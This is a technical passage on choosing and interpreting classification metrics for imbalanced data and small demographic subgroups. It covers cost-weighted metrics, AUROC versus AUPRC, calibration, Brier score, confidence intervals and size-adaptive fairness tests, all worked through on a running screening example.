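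2. Give each rare subtype a weight equal to the size of the largest common subtype divided by its own size. Common subtypes get a weight of 1.
3. For each person in the test set, multiply the predicted probability of each subtype by its weight and add up the results. Someone with a 70% chance of a subtype weighted 2 and a 30% chance of one weighted 20 gets a weight of 7.4.
4. Compute sensitivity and specificity with these weights and average them.

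In one illustration, a common subtype makes up 90% of the positives and has a sensitivity of 0.95, while a rare subtype makes up 10% and has a sensitivity of 0.10. Ordinary sensitivity is 0.865, but weighting the two subtypes equally gives 0.525.

They repeated the correlation test on two collections of data sets, again with random forests. The table shows how strongly balanced accuracy on the full test set correlated with the score for each subtype.

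| Data sets | Weights | Correlation with largest subtype | Correlation with smallest subtype |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (Bellinger and colleagues) | none | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| | true subtypes | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 8 from the Keel collection (Maxson and colleagues) | none | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| | predicted subtypes | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| | true subtypes | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 48 from the PMLB collection (Maxson and colleagues) | none | 0.99 | 0.79 |
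| | predicted subtypes | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| | true subtypes | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Predicted weights recover part of the correction in both collections. The evidence from the larger collection is stronger, because the smaller one has only 8 data sets and its correlations for the smallest subtype could easily be due to chance. Some data sets in the earlier study were also extremely small, including one with 3 positives and another with 15. Researchers created the rare labels in all of these tabular tasks by merging classes, so real subtypes may behave differently. Maxson and colleagues saw similar patterns in medical images and social media posts.

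The method relies on the second model, and weights were closer to the true ones where that model predicted subtypes better. This seriously limits the method for small groups, because a subtype with few training examples is hard to predict and also most needs a larger weight. Weighting can raise the score as well as lower it, because some rare subtypes are easy to recognise. Maxson and colleagues therefore present the weighted score as a diagnostic. A large difference from ordinary balanced accuracy suggests examining the subtypes separately. In group B, with 10 positives, there may be only one or two people of each subtype to examine.

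### Choosing by the cost of each error

Every metric that combines the two kinds of error weights them against each other, whether or not the evaluator chose the weights. Accuracy counts a missed patient the same as a false alarm. In group B, a missed patient lowers balanced accuracy by 0.05 and a false alarm lowers it by 0.0026, so one missed patient counts as much as 19 false alarms. In group A, one missed patient counts as much as about 2.3 false alarms. These weights come from the ratio of negatives to positives in each group, not from how much harm the errors cause.

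Researchers disagree about which single number is best. Chicco and Jurman, whose 2020 comparison Opitz cites, prefer MCC to both accuracy and F1, largely because it uses all four counts. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends *expected cost*, which adds up the errors, each weighted by its cost, over both F1 and MCC. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) also argues that expected cost is easier to interpret and to adapt to an application. Of the 32 measures that Van Calster and colleagues reviewed for medical models, F1 was the only one to fail both of their criteria. These were that correct probabilities should give the best expected score, and that a measure should either be purely statistical or account properly for the costs of errors.

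The case for choosing a metric based on costs is stronger when the consequences of a decision are known. In a simulation by Baygin and colleagues, a missed positive cost 20 times as much as a false alarm. Of five cut-offs applied to the same model's scores, the one with the highest F1 (0.74) had the highest cost, at 473.5 units per 1,000 people, and the one with the lowest F1 (0.52) had the lowest, at 274. MCC also gives little guidance about cost. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) found that, in one setting, the cut-offs maximising F1 and MCC both moved towards 0.99 as the base rate fell from one in 100 to one in a million. The best cut-off for balanced accuracy also shifted substantially.

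An evaluator can start by asking clinicians, or others who understand the consequences, how many false alarms they would accept to find one more positive. The answer need not be exact. For the ovarian tumour model, Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from several countries gave a range equivalent to 1.5 to 19 unnecessary operations per cancer treated. If missing a patient is as bad as *c* false alarms, the screening model is better than flagging nobody in group B when *c* is above about 2.4, the ratio calculated earlier. The model's errors are together as bad as 2*c* + 19 false alarms, while flagging everyone produces 190, so the model is also better than flagging everyone when *c* is below 85.5. Most of the clinicians' range falls between these limits, so for a similar illness they could agree on the model without agreeing on the exact value of *c*.

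*Net benefit*, a common measure in medical research, expresses the same comparison as a gain. It equals (TP − FP/*c*)/*n*, where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives and *n* is the number of people. At *c* = 9, it is 0.029 for the screening model in group B, 0 for flagging nobody and −0.056 for flagging everyone. Its highest possible value is the group's base rate, so it suits comparing models within a group but not comparing groups.

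| Purpose | Main metric | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a model for one group when the costs are roughly known | Expected cost or net benefit | The same figure for flagging nobody and for flagging everyone |
| Choose a model for one group when the costs are in dispute | Sensitivity and specificity | The range of cost ratios over which each model is cheapest |
| Find cases when a miss is the worse error | Sensitivity | Specificity, and precision at the group's real base rate |
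| Select people for a harmful or expensive intervention | Precision at the group's real base rate | Sensitivity and the number of people flagged |
| Compare how well a model serves different groups | Sensitivity and specificity in each group | The number of positives and negatives in each group |
| Summarise results for many groups | Lowest sensitivity and lowest specificity | The group where each occurs and its size |

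The relative weight of false alarms and missed cases may also differ between groups. Van Calster and colleagues note that the weight of each error can vary with a patient's characteristics and preferences. For example, a false alarm that leads to surgery may harm a frail woman over 80 more than a younger patient. An evaluator who uses different weights for different groups should state them and explain why, because giving false alarms more weight in one group also makes it easier to justify missing that group's patients.

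## Choosing metrics for scores and probabilities

Most classifiers give each person a score, often a probability, and predict positive when the score is above a chosen threshold. A model that answers "no" for everyone in group B might still score the 10 patients above the other 190 people, or its scores might be unrelated to who is ill. Both cases produce the same four counts, so telling them apart requires metrics that use the scores themselves.

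### The two curves and their areas

The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, which is one minus specificity, at every possible threshold. As the threshold falls, the curve runs from the bottom left, where the model flags nobody, to the top right, where it flags everyone. The area under the curve, *AUROC*, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scores.

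The *precision-recall curve* plots precision against sensitivity. Researchers usually estimate the area under it, *AUPRC*, by *average precision*, which is the mean of the precisions obtained by setting the threshold at each positive's score in turn. Random scores give an AUPRC of about the base rate, which is 0.30 in group A and 0.05 in group B.

For a given ROC curve, AUPRC depends on the base rate but AUROC does not. Suppose a model's false-alarm rate at any sensitivity *s* is *s*¹⁰. This invented curve passes close to the screening model's result, with 11% false alarms at a sensitivity of 0.80. Its AUROC is 0.91 at any base rate, but its AUPRC is 0.88 at a base rate of 30% and 0.73 at 5%. A weaker ranking, with a false-alarm rate of *s*⁴, has an AUROC of 0.80, but its AUPRC at a base rate of 30% is also 0.73. An auditor who found an AUPRC of 0.73 in both groups could therefore miss a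 large difference in how well the model ranks their members.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated three classifiers in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They drew 10,000 scores for each classifier, with one positive for every 1, 9 or 99 negatives, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median AUROC stayed constant as the ratio changed, while AUPRC changed drastically. Subtracting the base rate from AUPRC, dividing AUPRC by the base rate, or rescaling the area between the base rate and 1 did not remove this effect, because its size varies by classifier.

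### Pooled and within-group AUROC

Within one group, AUROC does not depend on the base rate, but pooling groups with different base rates can raise it. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, with base rates of 30% and 5%, and a model gives everyone in group A one score and everyone in group B a lower one. The model cannot distinguish sick from healthy people in the same group, so its AUROC within each group is 0.50. Its pooled AUROC, computed over all 577,500 pairs of one positive and one negative, is 0.72.

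| Positive from | Negative from | Pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 285,000 | 1 |
| A | A | 210,000 | 0.5 (tie) |
| B | B | 47,500 | 0.5 (tie) |
| B | A | 35,000 | 0 |

The credits add up to 413,750, so the pooled AUROC is 0.72. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) gives the general formula. The pooled AUROC is a sum over every ordered pair of groups *g* and *h*, including each group paired with itself. Each term is the product of the share of positives who are in *g*, the share of negatives who are in *h*, and the probability that a positive from *g* outscores a negative from *h*.

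A small group contributes very little to that sum. In the running example, only 1,900 of 20.8 million pairs have both members in group B. If the model's ranking within group B went from random to perfect and nothing else changed, the pooled AUROC would rise by less than 0.00005.

An evaluator should compute AUROC separately for each group. *Reranking individuals* (2024) recommends this for models that developers have altered to reduce bias. LFR, one method for reducing bias, left the ranking within groups essentially random on the Adult income data and a Dutch data set.

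Equal AUROCs within groups do not guarantee equal treatment when people from different groups compete for the same resource. Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression on data about defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The within-group AUROC was 0.74 for Black defendants and 0.70 for white defendants. However, the model ranked white non-reoffenders as safer than Black reoffenders in 81% of pairs, but ranked Black non-reoffenders as safer than white reoffenders in only 60%. If a court or clinic uses one ranked list for everybody, its evaluators need these cross-group figures too.

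Within-group AUROC can also help show whether a problem lies in the threshold or the ranking. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, tested a chest X-ray model and found that its specificity for the label "no finding" differed significantly between racial groups, while its AUROC did not. The groups had similar ROC curves, but the shared threshold fell at different points on them, which suggests a problem with the threshold more than with the ranking. In their other case study, of a skin-cancer model, accuracy differed significantly between subgroups, apparently because base rates did, but AUROC again did not differ significantly. Confidence intervals for AUROC are wide in small groups, so a non-significant difference there is weak evidence of equality.

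### The case for AUPRC on skewed data

Many researchers think AUROC makes models look too good when positives are rare, and that AUPRC is the better summary. For example, the screening model's false-alarm rate of 10% looks small on the ROC curve, but at a base rate of 1% the model's precision would be only 0.07. Richardson and colleagues trace the advice to an aside in a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich. The review *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* endorses the advice because AUROC can be high for models that fail to identify sepsis patients.

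This advice is still common. *VAE-Inf* (2026) says AUROC can be misleading under severe imbalance, citing a 2015 study by Saito and Rehmsmeier. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) used AUPRC on validation data to choose which version of a classifier to test.

*Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* (Ventura, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) reports a model that predicted which of 17,018 patients in hospital with COVID-19 would need kidney replacement therapy. The therapy was needed by 9.5% of them. The model's AUROC was 0.927, but it found only 35.6% of the patients who needed the therapy, with a precision of 52.7%. These figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 3%, so the threshold was strict. A lower one would have found more of those patients but raised more false alarms. The example shows that a model with a high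 AUROC may not be useful at a particular threshold, but it does not show that AUROC was a poor measure of the model's ranking.

### Three theorems against using AUPRC by default

In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024), McDermott, Zhang and colleagues dispute the idea that skew is a reason to prefer AUPRC to AUROC. Using language models to help search more than 1.5 million papers, they found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that did not make the claim.

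Their first theorem expresses both areas in terms of false alarms. Let *t* be the score of a randomly chosen positive, FPR(*t*) the share of negatives who score above *t*, and FR(*t*) the share of all people who do, which they call the model's *firing rate*. With base rate π and E for the average over positives,

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(*t*)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR(*t*) / FR(*t*)].

The second formula follows from the definition of precision. False alarms above *t* make up (1 − π) × FPR(*t*) of the population. Dividing this by the firing rate gives their share of the people flagged, and precision is one minus that share. AUPRC averages precision over the positives, so it weights each false-alarm rate by the inverse of the firing rate, whereas AUROC weights them all equally. In AUPRC, the same false-alarm rate counts 50 times as much at a threshold that flags 1% of people as at one that flags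 50%.

The second theorem concerns *mistakes*, which McDermott and colleagues define as cases where a negative is scored immediately above a positive. Correcting a mistake by swapping the two scores always raises AUROC by the same amount, but it raises AUPRC more when the scores are higher. In group B, each correction adds 1/1,900, or about 0.0005, to AUROC. If the highest score belongs to a healthy person and the second highest to a patient, swapping them raises precision at that patient from 1/2 to 1 and average precision by 0.05. If the last of the 10 patients is in 100th place, behind a healthy person in 99th, a swap raises average precision by only 0.0001.

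The third theorem extends this to two groups. Suppose that the model's probabilities are correct for the group with the lower base rate. As that base rate approaches zero, the probability that the mistake whose correction would raise AUPRC most lies entirely within the other group approaches 1. This happens because correct probabilities average out to the base rate, so the share of a group that scores above *t* can be at most the base rate divided by *t*. At a base rate of 5%, no more than 10% of the group can score above 0.5, and at 1%, no more than 2% can. Very little of the group is then left near the top of the ranking, where corrections raise AUPRC most.

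### Tests on synthetic and real data

McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with base rates of 0.05 and 0.01 and a starting AUROC of about 0.85. In one procedure, with 200 people per group, they corrected one mistake at a time for 50 steps, choosing the highest-scored mistake to improve AUPRC or a random one to improve AUROC. In the other, with 100 people per group, at each of 25 steps they tried 15 random reshufflings in which no score moved more than three places, and kept the one with the highest AUPRC or AUROC, depending on which they were improving. They repeated both procedures on 20 random data sets.

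Selecting for AUPRC improved the ranking mainly in the group with the higher base rate, and in the reshuffling test AUROC fell in the group with the lower base rate. Selecting for AUROC improved the ranking in both groups. However, the group with the lower base rate had 100 people and a base rate of 0.01, or about one positive, so its AUROC depended on where a single person ranked.

The real-data test used four data sets, each split by sex and by race. In each, McDermott and colleagues cut the larger group to the size of the smaller one and trained many versions of XGBoost, a tree-based model, with different settings and different weights on the two groups. They then measured how strongly overall AUPRC and overall AUROC each correlated, across these versions, with the gap in AUROC between the groups. A stronger correlation for AUPRC would mean that choosing models by AUPRC tends to benefit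 the group with the higher base rate.

| Data set and outcome | Split by | Base rates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, income over $50,000 | sex | 30.1%, 10.7% | 2.8 |
| Adult, income over $50,000 | race | 24.6%, 12.2% | 2.0 |
| MIMIC, death in intensive care | race | 13.9%, 9.3% | 1.5 |
| COMPAS, reoffending | sex | 52.0%, 39.4% | 1.3 |
| COMPAS, reoffending | race | 55.4%, 42.3% | 1.3 |
| LSAC, passing the bar exam | race | 96.5%, 77.2% | 1.25 |
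| MIMIC, death in intensive care | sex | 12.5%, 11.9% | 1.05 |
| LSAC, passing the bar exam | sex | 96.0%, 95.0% | 1.01 |

Results were mixed where the base rates were close, but AUPRC had the stronger link with the gap where they were further apart. Across the eight comparisons, the difference in base rates had a rank correlation of 0.905 (p = 0.002) with how much stronger AUPRC's link was. This supports the theory, but the eight points come from only four data sets, and none of the base-rate ratios is close to the fivefold ratio in the simulation. McDermott and colleagues describe the effect as mild.

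### What survives of each side

The case against AUPRC is strongest for comparing groups and for choosing one model for a mixed population. The third theorem does not apply within a single group, and it assumes correct probabilities and a base rate near zero. Pooled AUROC does not protect a small group either. Both experiments by McDermott and colleagues used groups of equal size, whereas group B makes up 2% of the running example and barely affects pooled AUROC.

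AUPRC is still useful when only the highest-scored people will receive an intervention and false alarms are expensive. McDermott and colleagues recommend it for such cases if fairness between groups is not a concern, as when chemists choose a few molecules for costly tests. They recommend AUROC for cancer screening, where missing a case is worse than raising a false alarm. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reports both, using average precision to show whether a model with a high AUROC is also acceptably precise among its top-ranked patients.

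Van Calster and colleagues disagree that skew should determine the choice between AUROC and AUPRC. They do not consider AUROC misleading, because it measures ranking and is not meant to reflect the costs of errors, but they add that no AUROC value is high enough to show that a model is useful. They object to AUPRC because it ignores true negatives and mixes ranking with usefulness. The published version of their review, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps AUROC among its essential measures and leaves AUPRC out.

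Richardson and colleagues suggest a compromise, *partial AUROC*, which is the area under the ROC curve up to a maximum false-alarm rate such as 10%. In their simulations, it distinguished two classifiers that had the same full AUROC but different rankings near the top, and it did not change with the base rate. Van Calster and colleagues see no basis in decision theory for partial AUROC, because the lowest specificity a clinic can tolerate depends on the base rate and the sensitivity. They add that partial AUROC loses the simple interpretation of full AUROC.

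The other compromise, the area under the *precision-recall-gain curve*, rescales precision and sensitivity so that random scores give 0 at any base rate π. Precision becomes (precision − π) / ((1 − π) × precision), and sensitivity is rescaled the same way. Sutariya and Petersen point out that this area can be undefined in small, skewed samples, because computing it requires a point where sensitivity equals the base rate. In group B, if the top-scored person is a patient, sensitivity starts at 1/10, already above the base rate of 0.05. If a single positive has the top score, the area is defined only when the number of positives squared is at least the group size, so group B would need at least 15 patients. The measure also has no lower limit. In *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark for predicting where species live, one model had a median of 0.87 across species and a worst value of −71.6.

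For group B, the safest choice is to report within-group AUROC for comparison with group A, along with precision and sensitivity at the intended threshold. Average precision can help compare candidate models within group B.

### Calibration by group

None of these areas under the curve measures whether a model's probabilities are correct. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every probability from the ovarian tumour model by 100 would leave AUROC and AUPRC unchanged, but no woman would then reach the 10% threshold for advanced surgery.

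*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, 20% of the people to whom it assigns a risk of 20% are positive. The simplest check is to divide the observed number of positives by the expected number, which is the sum of the predicted probabilities. For the ovarian model this ratio was 1.23, so there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. A *calibration plot* shows the observed frequency at each level of predicted risk.

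A model can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated in every group. In the two groups of 1,000, 350 of the 2,000 people are positive. A model that gave everyone a probability of 17.5% would be perfectly calibrated for the combined population, but its observed-to-expected ratio would be 1.71 in group A and 0.29 in group B. Giving each person their group's base rate would fix the calibration in both groups but would not distinguish patients from healthy people within either group. Calibration and ranking therefore need separate checks, particularly after steps that can distort probabilities, such as duplicating positives in the training data.

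The most common summary, *expected calibration error*, sorts people into bins by predicted risk and averages the gap between predicted and observed frequency. Sutariya and Petersen warn against comparing it between groups of different sizes, because chance gaps make it larger in small samples. Suppose a model's probabilities in group B were all extremely close to 5%, and correct. With 200 people in ten bins of 20, each bin would contain one positive on average, but many would contain none or two, and the error would average about 0.036. With 200,000 people, it would average about 0.001. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox uses a version corrected for this bias.

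### Brier score and log loss

Two measures combine ranking and calibration. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 for positives and 0 for negatives. *Log loss* is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower is better for both, and both are *strictly proper*, meaning that only the correct probabilities achieve the best expected score.

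Both look excellent in a skewed group. Predicting the base rate for everyone gives a Brier score of π(1 − π), which is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 in group B. The *Brier skill score* corrects for this:

Brier skill score = 1 − Brier / (π(1 − π)).

A model that does no better than predicting the base rate scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. The table shows the results of predicting each group's base rate for everyone in it.

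| Measure | Group A | Group B | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| AUPRC | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.0475 | 0 |
| Log loss | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Brier skill score | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The skill score is still a poor tool for comparing groups. The screening model has the same sensitivity and specificity in groups A and B. Suppose that in each group it gave one probability to everyone it flagged and another to everyone else, and that both were correct for that group. Group B would look better served judged by the Brier score (0.109 in group A and 0.038 in group B), but group A would judged by the skill score (0.48 and 0.20).

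The same reversal appears in Kallus and Zhou's results for the Adult data. Their logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.075 for Black people and 0.111 for white people. With base rates of about 12% and 25%, the skill scores are roughly 0.30 and 0.40. AUROC was slightly higher for Black people, at 0.92 against 0.90, so the lower skill score does not mean the model ranked them worse.

Log loss penalises confident misses more heavily than the Brier score does. If a model lowers an ill patient's predicted probability of disease from 5% to 0.1%, the squared error for that patient rises only from 0.90 to almost 1, but the log loss rises from 3.0 to 6.9. A predicted probability of exactly 0 would make the log loss infinite. This sensitivity helps detect a model that rules out disease too confidently in a small group, although one patient can dominate the group's average log loss.

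### Net benefit

Net benefit measures how useful a model's probabilities are for making a decision, by subtracting a weighted count of false alarms from the true positives. If a missed patient is as bad as *c* false alarms, the matching threshold is 1/(1 + *c*), so the ovarian model's 10% threshold corresponds to a *c* of 9. A *decision curve* plots the model's net benefit over the range of thresholds that clinicians consider reasonable, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating nobody. Van Calster and colleagues found that the ovarian model had a higher net benefit than both alternatives at every threshold from 5% to 40%.

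Calibration matters here because the threshold applies to the model's probabilities. If a model halves the true risks in group B, a patient with a 15% risk receives a probability of 7.5% and falls below the 10% threshold. Halving the risks would not change the within-group AUROC, but it would lower the net benefit. A decision curve for each group can reveal this loss if the group has enough positives to estimate it.

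## Measuring performance when a group has few cases of the rare label

Sensitivity in group B depends only on its 10 positives, so testing the screening model on another thousand healthy people from the group would make its accuracy and specificity more certain, but not its sensitivity. Evaluators therefore need to report the number of positives beside every sensitivity figure, along with the range of values the data support.

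### Intervals for a proportion

A 95% *confidence interval* comes from a procedure that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The simplest version, the *Wald interval*, extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed proportion *p*, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is unreliable with few cases. For the screening model's 8 patients out of 10, it runs from 0.55 to 1.05, although a proportion can't exceed 1. For the always-no model's 0 out of 10, it has zero width, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

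The *Wilson interval* avoids both faults. It keeps every candidate value that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed proportion, and it calculates the standard error from the candidate value instead of the observed one. With *z* = 1.96, the limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 8 out of 10, the centre is (0.80 + 0.192)/1.384 = 0.717 and the half-width is 0.227, so the interval runs from 0.49 to 0.94.

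The *exact interval*, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit, 0.44, is the sensitivity at which a model would find 8 or more of 10 patients only 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit, 0.97, is the sensitivity at which a model would find 8 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The exact interval contains the true sensitivity at least 95% of the time, and usually more, so it is wider than Wilson's interval. Wilson's interval contains the true sensitivity close to 95% of the time on average, but less often for some true values.

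| Group B | Count | Proportion | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, always-no model | 190 of 200 | 0.95 | 0.91–0.97 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Accuracy, screening model | 179 of 200 | 0.895 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.84–0.93 |
| Sensitivity, always-no model | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0–0.28 | 0–0.31 |
| Sensitivity, screening model | 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.49–0.94 | 0.44–0.97 |

The two sensitivity intervals do not overlap, so ten positive cases are enough to distinguish a model that finds most of them from one that finds none. Ten are too few to show whether the screening model finds half of the group's positive cases or nine in ten.

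The same pattern appears in larger data sets. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. On 908 images that also showed a lung lesion, its accuracy was 0.92 ± 0.02 and its sensitivity 0.44 ± 0.11. On 1,164 images of Black patients, its sensitivity was 0.60 ± 0.06. Judging by the widths of the sensitivity intervals, the first group had roughly 75 positive cases and the second roughly 250.

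These formulas assume that cases are independent and that each comes from a different person. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed a test of speech-recognition systems with 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. Treating every recording as independent gave strong evidence (p < 0.001) that race and gender interacted in the systems' error rates, but that evidence disappeared after averaging each speaker's recordings. Hospital data raise the same problem when one patient has several admissions, and the safe choice for *n* is the number of patients.

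### How many positives an evaluation needs

To estimate a sensitivity of about *s* to within ±*d*, an evaluator needs roughly

positives = 1.96² × *s*(1 − *s*) / *d*².

Estimating a sensitivity of 0.80 with a margin of error of 0.10 at 95% confidence requires 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or 62 positives. Dividing that by the base rate gives the number of people to test.

| Margin | Positives needed | People, base rate 30% | People, base rate 5% | People, base rate 1% |
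|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.10 | 62 | 207 | 1,240 | 6,200 |
| ±0.05 | 246 | 820 | 4,920 | 24,600 |

Group B would need about six times its present 200 people to reach the looser margin. Because the group makes up 2% of the population, an evaluator who sampled everyone at random would have to test 62,000 people to find that many.

A sample of 1,240 people contains 62 positives on average but fewer than that about half the time. A sample of about 1,450 would have a 90% chance of containing at least 62. The formula also depends on a guess at the sensitivity. A guess of 0.50 requires the most positives, 97 instead of 62.

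For their chest X-ray test set, Sutariya and Petersen sampled 35 positives for each diagnostic label in each of five racial groups, or all the available positives if there were fewer. With 35 positives and a sensitivity of 0.80, the margin of error is about ±0.13, which is small enough to detect a large gap between groups but not a moderate one.

### Intersections run out of positives

Combining attributes quickly leaves few cases in each group. Two sexes, five age bands and six ethnic groups make 60 groups, so a test set with 500 positives has an average of about 8 per group. In the diabetes data used by Herlihy and colleagues, a test sample of 5,000 patients included 2,689 women. Of these, 620 were over 80, and only 6 of those were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of sex, age and race each had fewer than 25 patients, whatever their label. Analysts often drop such groups or merge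 them into a category called "other", which hides any harm to them.

*Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) reports a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients, with results for 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance. The groups had a median of 45.5 patients and 5 deaths. Sensitivity ranged from 0.33 to 1.00, but the paper attributes the extremes partly to groups with little data. Its main comparison covers only groups with at least 100 patients and 5 deaths. Five deaths are still too few to estimate sensitivity precisely, because a model that detects 4 of 5 has a 95% Wilson interval from 0.38 to 0.96.

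When groups have few positives, chance alone can make measured sensitivity vary widely between them. Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of 0.80 in all 60 groups and each group has 8 positives. On average, ten groups would have a measured sensitivity of 1.00, and three or four would have 0.50 or lower. The worst group's measured sensitivity would be 0.50 or lower in 97% of such test sets. A worst-group figure based on so few positives is therefore almost uninformative about the model, unless the evaluator compares it with the figure that a model equally good in every group would produce by chance.

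### AUROC in very small groups

DeLong's method, the usual way to compute a confidence interval for AUROC, fails in very small groups. It calculates the share of negatives that each positive outranks and the share of positives that outrank each negative, then estimates uncertainty from how much these shares vary. If all 10 patients in group B scored above all 190 healthy people, every share would be 1, so the interval would run from 1 to 1. With two or three positives, the method estimates the variation among positives from only two or three numbers.

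Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox, *meval*, uses DeLong's method by default but switches to Newcombe's method for groups of 50 people or fewer and for any group with an AUROC of exactly 1. Newcombe's method calculates the uncertainty at each candidate AUROC, much as Wilson's does for a proportion. If the ranking in group B is perfect, Newcombe's method gives an interval from about 0.90 to 1.

The other common approach is the *bootstrap*, which draws many new samples from the test data with replacement, recalculates the metric on each and reports the middle 95% of the results. In a group of 50 people with two positives, about 13% of these samples contain no positives, which leaves AUROC undefined. When cases are few, meval therefore draws the positives and the negatives separately, so that every sample has both. This keeps the metric defined but adds no information, because each sample reuses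 the same two positives.

### A test that adapts to group size

A common audit reports unfairness whenever the gap between groups exceeds a fixed limit, such as 0.10. That rule treats a gap measured on ten people like a gap measured on ten thousand. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, replace it with a significance test whose form depends on the counts. Their main version tests *statistical parity*, the difference between the share of a group that gets a positive prediction and the share of everyone else who does. It has four steps:

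1. Count the people with positive and negative predictions, inside and outside the group. This gives four counts.
2. If every count is at least 30, use a *Wald test*. Divide the difference between the two shares by its standard error, √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂), and report a disparity if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.
3. If any count is below 30, add one imaginary person to each of the four. The new counts define a *Dirichlet distribution*, which describes how plausible each combination of the four underlying probabilities is. Draw many combinations from it, calculate the difference in shares for each, and take the middle 95% of the results. Statisticians call this a *credible interval*.
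4. In the small-count case, report a disparity if the credible interval excludes zero.

The switch matters because the Wald standard error shrinks towards zero when nearly everyone in a small group gets the same prediction. For a group of only two people in the Adult income data, the Wald interval for the difference ran from −0.204 to −0.192, which looks precise, and the bootstrap gave the same interval. The Dirichlet interval ran from −0.190 to 0.488.

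Ferrara and colleagues switched to the Wald test at a count of 30, a rule of thumb, and then varied this cut-off. Across all groups and 20 random splits of the Adult data, the procedure flagged 1,159 disparities with a cut-off of 1 and 1,097 with a cut-off of 30. The total hardly changed for cut-offs from 10 to 1,000.

Statistical parity is the wrong quantity to test in the running example. The screening model flags 31% of group A and 13.5% of group B, so the test would report a disparity, although the gap comes entirely from the different base rates. Ferrara and colleagues also give a version for equal opportunity, which applies the same steps to actual positives only. Among these, the model finds 8 and misses 2 in group B, and finds 2,352 and misses 588 in group A. The smallest of the four counts is 2, so the Dirichlet method applies. The credible interval for the gap in sensitivity runs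 from about −0.32 to +0.14, and the test reports no disparity. For the always-no model, the interval runs from −0.80 to about −0.5, and the test reports a disparity.

With 10 positives, this test shows a disadvantage for group B only if the model finds 5 or fewer of them. If the true sensitivity were 0.60 in group B and 0.80 in group A, that would happen 37% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 40 positives, or 800 people at group B's base rate. Finding "no significant disparity" with 10 positives is therefore weak evidence that the model is equally sensitive in both groups.

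### The smallest group that a test can judge

Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence, which Ferrara and colleagues call the *resolution limit*. When the model gives negative predictions to 90% of the population, the test cannot detect a disadvantage in a group with fewer than 35 members, even if all of them get negative predictions.

The limit of 35 members follows from step 3. If none of a group's *n* members has a positive prediction, the credible interval for the group's true rate of positive predictions has an upper end of 1 − 0.025^(1/(*n* + 1)). This has to be below the rate for everyone else, which is 10% here, and that first happens at *n* = 35. The same calculation gives 71 members when the model gives positive predictions to 5% of people, and 367 when it does so for 1%. The limit rises as positive predictions become rarer because it is then less surprising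 for a small group to have none.

For sensitivity, the number of positives a group needs before a test can detect a disparity depends on the share of positives the model finds outside the group. If the model finds 80% of them, two positives in the group are enough, provided it misses both. If it finds only 10%, the group needs 35 positives, all missed. A model that finds few positives anywhere can therefore miss every positive in a small group without any test being able to show a disparity.

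### Who has to prove what

One way to handle noisy estimates for small groups is to tolerate larger gaps in those groups. Kearns and colleagues (2018) multiply each group's gap by the group's share of the population before comparing it with the limit. In the running example, the always-no model has a sensitivity gap of 0.80 in a group with 2% of the population. The weighted gap is 0.016, so the model would pass with a limit of 0.02.

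In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) object that weighting a group's gap by its share of the data lowers the standard for the groups that fairness rules are meant to protect. They add that it discourages data collection, because a group's weighted gap grows as its share does. They also estimate that an audit in Europe could involve 2,592 groups from just six attributes, so small groups would be normal.

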